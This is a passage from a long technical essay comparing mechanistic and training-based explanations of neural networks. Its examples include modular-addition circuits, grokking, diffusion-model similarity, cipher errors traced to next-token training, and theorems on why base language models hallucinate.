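The theorem describes the best solutions under the penalty but doesn't prove that training reaches them. The networks it covers also have middle layers that do little more than rotate their input, whereas the layers of a real network compute different things. Many developers use weight decay, so the proof is better evidence that noise can produce convergence than that it actually does in large models.

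### Similar images from different diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The models differed in their architecture (some used convolutional networks and others used transformers), their training procedures and how they removed the noise. From the same starting noise, they produced similar images.

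Similar outputs needn't come from similar representations. The similarity in outputs may also have a simple equilibrium explanation. When a network is trained with squared error to predict a clean image from a noisy one, the best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. This average depends on the data, not on the architecture.

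That explanation is incomplete, because with a finite training set the exact solution would only reproduce training images. The seven models are also similar when they generate new images, so the networks must share some bias that makes them deviate from the exact solution in similar ways. Some of the methods train one diffusion model to copy another, which makes agreement less surprising. Because all seven models used the same dataset, the comparison doesn't show whether the similarity would persist with different data.

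### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same output but very different internals. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site made altered versions of the networks behind them. Over many generations, this produced a picture of a skull.

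Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form, gave that architecture new random weights, and trained it with stochastic gradient descent to draw the same skull. The pictures from the two networks look identical.

Each neuron's activation across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers could see what each one did. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing some individual weights of the Picbreeder network altered the skull in sensible ways, such as changing the height of its mouth, while changing any single weight of the trained network distorted the picture. The difference remained when the researchers trained ReLU networks and when they changed many weights at once in random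 directions.

The skull image includes every pixel the networks have to colour, so further tests of their outputs could not reveal the difference between them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes more generally that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. The skull networks differ in how they respond to changes in their weights, which could affect how well they learn something new.

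The experiment doesn't refute the contravariance principle, which predicts many solutions to an easy task like drawing one picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, and so on up to trillions, which would test whether harder tasks lead to more similar representations.

Their evidence about large language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that it used different methods for objects and animals. GPT-4 got such questions right, but its correct answers don't show whether it learned a single method or just more separate ones.

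Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order in which a network learns things affects its internal representation. The Picbreeder network's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. When earlier work used the same evolutionary algorithm to target Picbreeder images directly, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. If the order does matter, explaining a network's representation requires knowing its history, which an equilibrium explanation leaves out.

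### Equal scores and unfamiliar images

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that networks with equal test scores can behave differently on unfamiliar data. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data.

In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Sampling error with 50,000 images would account for only about 0.2 points of that deviation. Accuracy on the ordinary images didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered ones.

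Networks with equal accuracy can give different outputs, even on familiar data. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, although their accuracy on those images varied by only 0.2 percentage points. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the copies were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet images and two networks can be wrong in different ways.

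D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger model, trained on 300 million images before its final training on ImageNet. Pairs of these models disagreed on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the ObjectNet images. A larger model and more data may reduce disagreement, though these models all started their final training from the same weights, which would also make them more alike.

More recent work, including the results on financial time series in *Same Error, Different Function*, suggests that the problem remains. The skull networks also show that two networks can differ internally even when they give the same output for every input.

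Researchers could test whether networks with more similar representations also make more similar mistakes. They could measure the neighbour overlap between each pair of the 50 ResNets and check whether pairs with more overlap disagree less on pixelated images.

### Does convergence explain anything?

How well the three claims hold up depends on what changes between the networks:

| Change | Same outputs on familiar data | Same representation | Same behaviour on unfamiliar data |
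|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Similar accuracy, but some different labels | Proved only for special linear networks | No, for ResNet-50 on pixelated images |
| Architecture | Similar images from diffusion models | Some shared neighbours | Not tested in these studies |
| Pictures or captions as data | Outputs not comparable | A few shared neighbours, more with detailed captions | Not tested in these studies |
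| Training method | Yes, for the skull | No, for the skull | Not applicable to the skull |

Where networks do have similar representations, the similarity still needs an explanation. The fact that other networks have the same representation doesn't explain why a given network has it, just as even sex ratios in other species don't explain the ratio in ours. Simon and colleagues say that universal behaviours help to clarify which phenomena need explaining. On that view, convergence is a reason to look for a shared cause.

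Networks may develop similar representations for reasons other than the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers' preferences and the available hardware may also push models towards similar designs. Networks trained on the same websites will also pick up the same quirks from them.

If co-occurrence in the data causes the convergence, changing which things occur together should change the representation, while changing the optimizer should matter little as long as training gets close to the best solution. If the noise in stochastic gradient descent causes it, convergence should weaken with stronger weight decay, or with smaller learning rates that bring training closer to gradient flow. Researchers could test these explanations by training pairs of networks on the same data with different settings and measuring how many neighbours they share.

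## How do the two kinds of explanation compare on one network?

Researchers have applied both kinds of explanation to small networks that do modular addition. They have taken the networks apart, and they have also worked out what training should produce. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number p (the modulus) and keeping the remainder, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. Most of these networks use a prime modulus, such as 113.

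### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They then worked out how the trained network finds an answer:

1. The first layer, called the embedding, turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. This places the numbers around a circle. The whole number k is the frequency, and the network uses several.
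2. The middle layers combine these values using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right, and adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° on the circle and 80 is at 328.1°. The identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for the sum, which is the point at 38.2°. The number 17 is at that same point, so it gets a score of 1.

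However, a single frequency barely separates 17, the correct answer, from some wrong ones. Eight steps at frequency 14 make almost exactly one full turn, so 9 and 25, which are each eight steps from 17, both score 0.998. But 25 scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The trained network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and no other answer gets more than about 2.6.

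Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

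The formulas also accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the intermediate values they describe. The explanation therefore comes close to the step-by-step match that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. But it doesn't explain why the network uses circles when a lookup table with one entry for each pair would fit the training data just as well.

### Why circles?

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the circles from the maximum margin. They studied a simpler network, in which each hidden unit adds

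(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c. Here u_a and v_b are the unit's weights for the two inputs, and w_c is its weight for the answer. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's, on whichever pair has the smallest gap, for weights of a fixed total size.

They proved that in every network of this kind with the largest possible margin, every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit, and each active unit uses a single frequency, so its u, v and w are all cosine waves.

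The first property follows from expanding the square into u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b². Each squared term depends on only one input, which alone gives no information about the sum, so on average only the middle term helps. Its average contribution is a sum over frequencies, where each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in u, v and w. If a unit with all its weight in one frequency contributes 1, dividing its squared weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2. Each product then falls to 0.354 and the total to 0.707, so a unit does best with one frequency.

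The network as a whole needs all the frequencies because the margin depends on the best wrong answer. With p = 113 and all 56 frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The margin is therefore 1.01 per frequency, compared with 0.48 for the five frequencies in the transformer.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their input, and it has no biases or trainable embedding.
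- It has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units.
- The training data include every possible pair.
- The size of the weights is measured by adding up the cubes of the units' weight lengths (the L₂,₃ norm).
- Training reaches the maximum margin.

The third assumption leaves no unseen pairs, so the theorem can't explain why a network generalises to them. Under the fourth, spreading the weights over many units doesn't reduce the output for a given penalty, because the penalty and a unit's output both grow with the cube of the unit's weight length. Under ordinary weight decay, which uses squares, spreading the same total penalty over eight times as many of these units would cut the output to about 35%. For the last assumption, Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem that the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. That theorem doesn't guarantee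 that gradient descent finds this network.

The experiments used networks with 500 hidden units, trained to add modulo 71. The squaring network, trained with the matching penalty, approached the predicted margin. Nearly every unit used a single frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared about equally often. A ReLU network with ordinary weight decay also used all the frequencies, but its units typically had only about 90% of their power in one frequency.

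Morwani and colleagues also describe a lookup-table network that gets every sum right with two hidden units for each pair of inputs. For p = 71, even with the best balance between its weights, its margin is about a sixth of the maximum. So if training favours large margins, it should favour circles over this table.

### Five frequencies or all of them?

The theorem predicts 56 frequencies for p = 113, but the transformer used five. The transformer has attention and a trainable embedding, so strictly speaking the two explanations concern different networks, and the mismatch doesn't refute the theorem.

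McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on whether it has a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learned all the frequencies. Adding either one reduced the number to a handful, and that number grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

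They also proved that a few frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the others. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by at least a tenth of the maximum. For a modulus ten times larger, the same guarantee requires six. But they say they don't know why training stops at a few frequencies when more would give a larger margin.

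One possible reason is the effect that favours the flat square over the tetrahedron in deep classifiers. In a ReLU network with fixed inputs and ordinary weight decay, the penalty for using a frequency is proportional to its strength. With a trainable embedding in front, the penalty is proportional to strength^(2/3), which makes a few strong frequencies cheaper than many weak ones. These are the relative penalties for giving the right answer the same lead modulo 113:

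| Layers of weights | The transformer's five frequencies | All 56 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.80 |

Adding the embedding changes the more efficient option from all 56 to five, as in the experiments. This rough calculation ignores attention and assumes that training finds the most efficient solution.

None of this explains why the transformer learned the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, since multiplying all five by 2 (modulo 113) would give another set with the same margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some features an advantage over others. Explaining why these five emerged therefore requires knowing the starting weights.

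### The late jump

Nanda and colleagues' transformer got all its training pairs right early on but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had already discovered this delayed jump and called it grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could track how it formed. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples without using those frequencies. The circular mechanism then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism.

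Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a general solution replaces the memorised one. They call a solution efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Under weight decay, a network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its total loss by shifting weight from a less efficient solution to a more efficient one. Grokking requires a general solution that is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn.

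The amount of data determines which solution is more efficient. A network that memorises must store something for every new example, while the circular method already gives the right answer for that example. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient.

If the lookup table has to store only D pairs, its margin is proportional to 1/D, while the circular solution's margin doesn't fall as D grows. In the kind of network Morwani and colleagues study, with p = 113, the table has the larger margin below about 1,700 pairs, and the circular solution has the larger margin above that. The critical size would be different for a transformer, and there may be more efficient ways to memorise than the table.

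Varma and colleagues tested the idea in transformers. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores. Networks that used the circular method needed weights of about the same size however large the dataset was. But efficiency varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the circular ones.

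### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

This is an equilibrium explanation because the size of the dataset determines where training should end, regardless of where it starts. Varma and colleagues used it to predict two things that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

The first prediction, called ungrokking, is that a network that has learned the general solution should turn back into a memoriser if it is trained further on a small enough part of the same data. Transformers that had reached perfect accuracy on all the pairs were trained further on only some of them. When this subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell almost to zero. The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this threshold, because weight decay penalises both solutions. The curves for different strengths did almost coincide. The same pattern appeared on other tasks.

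Ungrokking is strong evidence because these networks started with the circular solution, and removing examples, without adding new ones, was enough to make them lose it.

The second prediction, semi-grokking, was that near the critical size, a network might improve late but only partly. Varma and colleagues did 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking, including one that reached 83% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before becoming perfect, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have done the same. If so, those networks were still changing, and their accuracy wasn't an equilibrium.

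Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability would exclude this explanation of grokking as non-ontic, because efficiency is a ratio that a researcher calculates and not a component of the network. That isn't a reason to reject the explanation, because the ratio of resources needed to raise a son or a daughter isn't a component of any animal either, yet changing it changes the sex ratio. A better reason for doubt is that the explanation assumes a separate memorising circuit. Nanda and colleagues found the circular circuit in the weights, but Varma and colleagues measured memorisation mainly in other networks, which were trained on random labels.

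### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking can happen without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues admit is the biggest problem for their explanation. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues had seen networks that did. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is itself biased towards efficient solutions, which would explain why reducing weight decay usually delays grokking further rather than preventing it. The maximum-margin theorems make this plausible, since a large margin also means large scores from small weights.

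Later work found a different cause in at least one case. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network to fit a polynomial using plain gradient descent, and it grokked without weight decay. They argue that the network first fits its training examples in the kernel regime, where it behaves like a linear model, and learns useful features only later, when it enters the rich regime. On this view, the delay depends partly on how the network is initialized.

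Both explanations may be right, for different networks. One test is to vary the strength of weight decay and the scale of the starting weights separately and see which one changes the delay.

The length of the delay also depends on the task and the data. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs to be added rose from two to five. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the loss on training pairs and on new pairs fell together, so there was no delay.

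### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can place numbers on the same circles but add them differently. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and discovered another, which they called the pizza.

The pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock, the right answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint is the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

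The two methods therefore score answers differently. The clock gives answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), while the pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. In a network with constant attention that added modulo 59, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

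When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza network's circles, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

The architecture affects which method a network learns. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the learned method switched abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel.

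Morwani and colleagues' theorem explains a preference for circles but not the choice between the clock and the pizza, since both methods use circles. McCracken and colleagues argue that this choice is a detail, and that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller moduli like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates. In the sum 50 + 80, frequency 14 favours 17 and numbers a few steps of 8 away, such as 1, 9, 25 and 33. Other frequencies favour different groups, and 17 is the only number that all the frequencies favour strongly.

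To support this, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and replaced their hidden units with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% under most training settings, although the deeper layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that the different architectures all carry out the same geometric map, but through different intermediate steps. Two angles together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the map adds them to give a point on a circle.

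The shared structure seems to hold over a wide range. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also have a few dominant frequencies. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) used topology to check that the circle isn't an artefact of plotting many dimensions in two. It found that a persistent loop appeared in the full set of activations when the network grokked.

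But a more general description supports fewer predictions. The abstract algorithm applies to both clock and pizza networks, so we can't use it to predict that a pizza network with only one circle will fail on numbers opposite each other on that circle. Whether the two count as the same algorithm depends on whether the goal is to explain why networks can add at all or to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

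### Which questions does each explanation answer?

The margin and efficiency explanations are both structural, and the table treats them together.

| Question | Mechanistic explanation | Structural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the network answer 17 to 50 + 80? | Its five frequencies all favour 17 | Only that it had learned a general solution |
| Why does it use circles? | No answer | Circles give large scores from small weights |
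| Why these five frequencies? | It identifies them but doesn't explain the choice | No answer, because other sets work equally well |
| Why did accuracy jump late? | The circular mechanism grew slowly, and the memorised answers then faded | The circular solution is more efficient but slower to learn |
| What if someone deletes frequency 14? | The loss rises | No prediction for a finished network |
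| What if someone continues training on far fewer pairs? | No prediction | The network goes back to memorising |

The two explanations of the late jump don't conflict, and Varma and colleagues relied on the mechanistic one to find networks that used the general solution. They checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric components that Nanda and colleagues had identified.

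### Physics, biology and learning rules

Simon and colleagues expect this sort of cooperation between learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability. They compare gradients to forces, and a trained network at a minimum of the loss to a physical system at equilibrium. They want learning mechanics to make quantitative predictions from first principles and to leave out detail, arguing that a map as detailed as the world would be useless.

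They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Modular addition is one of these, so the theory's failure to predict five frequencies isn't strong evidence against learning mechanics. Its success in predicting circles also isn't strong evidence that it will work for large language models.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording place more emphasis on learning in their 2019 essay *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code is much easier to understand than the weights. They suggest that brains may be similar, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to the rules of learning and development.

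Modular addition supports only part of their argument. The network's architecture, data and training method take a few lines to describe, and Morwani and colleagues derived circles from such a description. But they did so after Nanda and colleagues had found the circles by examining trained weights. The results of a short, readable training program can still be hard to predict.

Mechanists reply that understanding a system should allow us to control it. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019), written for neuroscientists, requires a mechanistic explanation to allow accurate manipulation of the system. Millière and Buckner likewise argue that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for manipulation and control that explanations based on general laws don't.

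This is right about trained networks. Nobody could have predicted from the efficiency theory that deleting frequency 14 would damage this transformer while deleting frequency 15 would not. But Varma and colleagues changed only a network's training data and made it lose its ability to add, a result they predicted without knowing which frequencies it used. Someone who controls a network's training can use either kind of explanation to change what it does, but changing the finished network without retraining it requires knowing its parts.

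## Can the pressures of training explain what language models do?

Nobody has analysed a large language model as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues analysed their adding network. Some researchers therefore start with what training rewards. They work out how a network that did well in training would behave, then check whether real models behave that way.

A language model goes through at least two rounds of training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, to give answers that people prefer or to reason through problems. An explanation that relies on pretraining may no longer apply once post-training changes the training objective.

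### Likely answers are easier

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that we should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve. Biologists reason about animals this way. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, and McCoy and colleagues expected this to affect the models' performance even on tasks that have one right answer and that have nothing to do with probability.

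One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it got 97% right if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

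Next-word training could make a model's decoding of a coded word depend on how common the possible answers are. Suppose the model's reading of the coded word favours the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that position. Together, these odds favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. If the model decoded perfectly, it would have overwhelming evidence for the right word, and it wouldn't matter how common the word was. The explanation therefore depends on both imperfect decoding and training on text.

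How common a task is matters too. In internet text, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common as those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Similarly, it could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

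McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis because pretraining is much longer. OpenAI's o1 was a good test of that choice, since OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested the preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between the least and most likely answers was no smaller than GPT-4's.

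With o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more "thinking tokens" (the steps it writes before answering) on the second letters. On the easy versions of the tasks, its scores were too close to perfect to show much difference. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with "i", it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

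McCoy and colleagues say these results fit their approach, because o1 probably went through a lot of next-word training as well as training to reason. But a mixture of two pressures would fit almost any result between GPT-4's and a perfect score. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training to reason, since OpenAI hasn't published exactly how o1 works. A stronger test would be to add many messages with a shift of 12 to one model's pretraining text and check whether that shift became as easy for the model as a shift of 13.

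The prediction for a new model pretrained on text is that it will either be less accurate or use more tokens when the correct answer is unlikely text. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so testing this on current models may require harder tasks. The prediction doesn't cover which mistake a model will make. Next-word training explains why GPT-4 replaced one ordinary sentence with another, but not why the new sentence was about the apocalypse.

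### Facts that appear only once

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

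The proof uses the language model as a judge. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judge sees a mixture, half from the training text and half random errors, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. It can go wrong in two ways:

- It may accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts 10% of all errors, the model must generate those errors at least 10% of the time.
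- It may reject valid statements. Suppose that 30% of the training text falls below the threshold, and that the model produces statements below the threshold equally often. The valid ones among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

If the judge is wrong on a share m of the mixture, the model's error rate e therefore satisfies

e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

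Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge one it has never seen. If we remove a random example from the training data, the person it concerns is missing from the rest exactly when that person appeared only once. The share of examples that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next question will be about somebody new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

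The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With N training examples, a share s of them appearing once, and 364 wrong dates per person, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

e ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.2 and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no useful minimum.

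### Why a base model doesn't just admit ignorance

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But if only 10% of the answers in the training text were "I don't know", its δ would be 0.9, and the minimum would vanish. So the argument depends on pretraining making δ small.

Kalai and colleagues show that training should push δ towards zero. They multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss, and gradient descent should find it.

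This is an equilibrium argument, but it only requires training to have levelled off in this one direction, which seems plausible even for a model that is still improving in others. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions support the argument. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning made the match worse. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about models after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

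Some other errors follow from the architecture. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", it must therefore give "her mind" the same probability whether the sentence began with "She lost it and" or "He lost it and", and likewise for "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Like the constraint on networks with a single monotone unit per layer, this one holds for any weights and any amount of training.

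### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to because of how developers measure progress. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

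"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring a correct answer as 1 point, "I don't know" as 0, and a wrong answer as a loss of t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, which looks like a slip). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

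In this part of the explanation, the scoring rule plays the same role as the relative parental investment required for sons and daughters in Fisher's argument, in that changing it changes the best strategy. But the proof shows only which strategy scores best. How closely real models follow that strategy depends on how strongly developers train and select for those scores. Researchers could measure how closely models follow it by giving two copies of a base model the same post-training, except with different penalties for wrong answers.

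The statistical part has also drawn some criticism. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 theorem becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds a further assumption about probabilities. The theorem also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. This is reasonable for birthdays, but not for a person's native language, which a model can often guess from their name.

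*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship by treating the 2023 bound as an equation and fitting it to data. The coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The paper adds that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unobservable. Kalai and colleagues think that anyone can estimate their simpler δ by comparing training text with the model's output, but outsiders seldom have the training text.

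Someone with access to the training data can count the facts that appear in it only once and predict a minimum error rate for a new base model before training it. The theory does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave the date 15 June on one attempt and 1 January on another.

### Remembering urns or counting balls

A language model can also learn a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will translate it. Researchers call this in-context learning and have found that networks do it in different ways. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*.

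In their simplest experiment, a small transformer is given a sequence of coloured balls, each drawn from the same urn and then put back, and predicts the next colour. Training uses a fixed set of urns. One good strategy is to memorise all the urns and work out which one the balls are coming from. Another is to estimate the mix of colours from the balls drawn so far, without memorising the urns.

Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red. After red, red, blue, the memorising strategy gives the next ball a 70% chance of being red, while the generalising strategy gives it 60%. Memorising works better on the training urns. But if the balls come from a new urn that is half red, the memorising strategy eventually settles on a 20% chance of red, whereas the generalising strategy approaches the correct 50%.

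Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training sequences. C is how much more complex that strategy is, because it has to store every urn. Each strategy's complexity is estimated by compressing its code and data with ordinary compression software and raising the result to the power β. This is a trade-off between loss and complexity, like the free energy in singular learning theory, but the weight of the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps.

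They fitted only α, β and γ, using part of the data from 11 training runs, and then predicted the networks' outputs under other conditions without looking at the weights. The formula predicted the outputs very well in 72 such comparisons, which varied network width, prompt length and task size. In a linear regression task, for example, it explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average.

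Some invented numbers show how the network's strategy can change. Let α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 10.

| Training steps | Log odds | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 5 | 99.3% |

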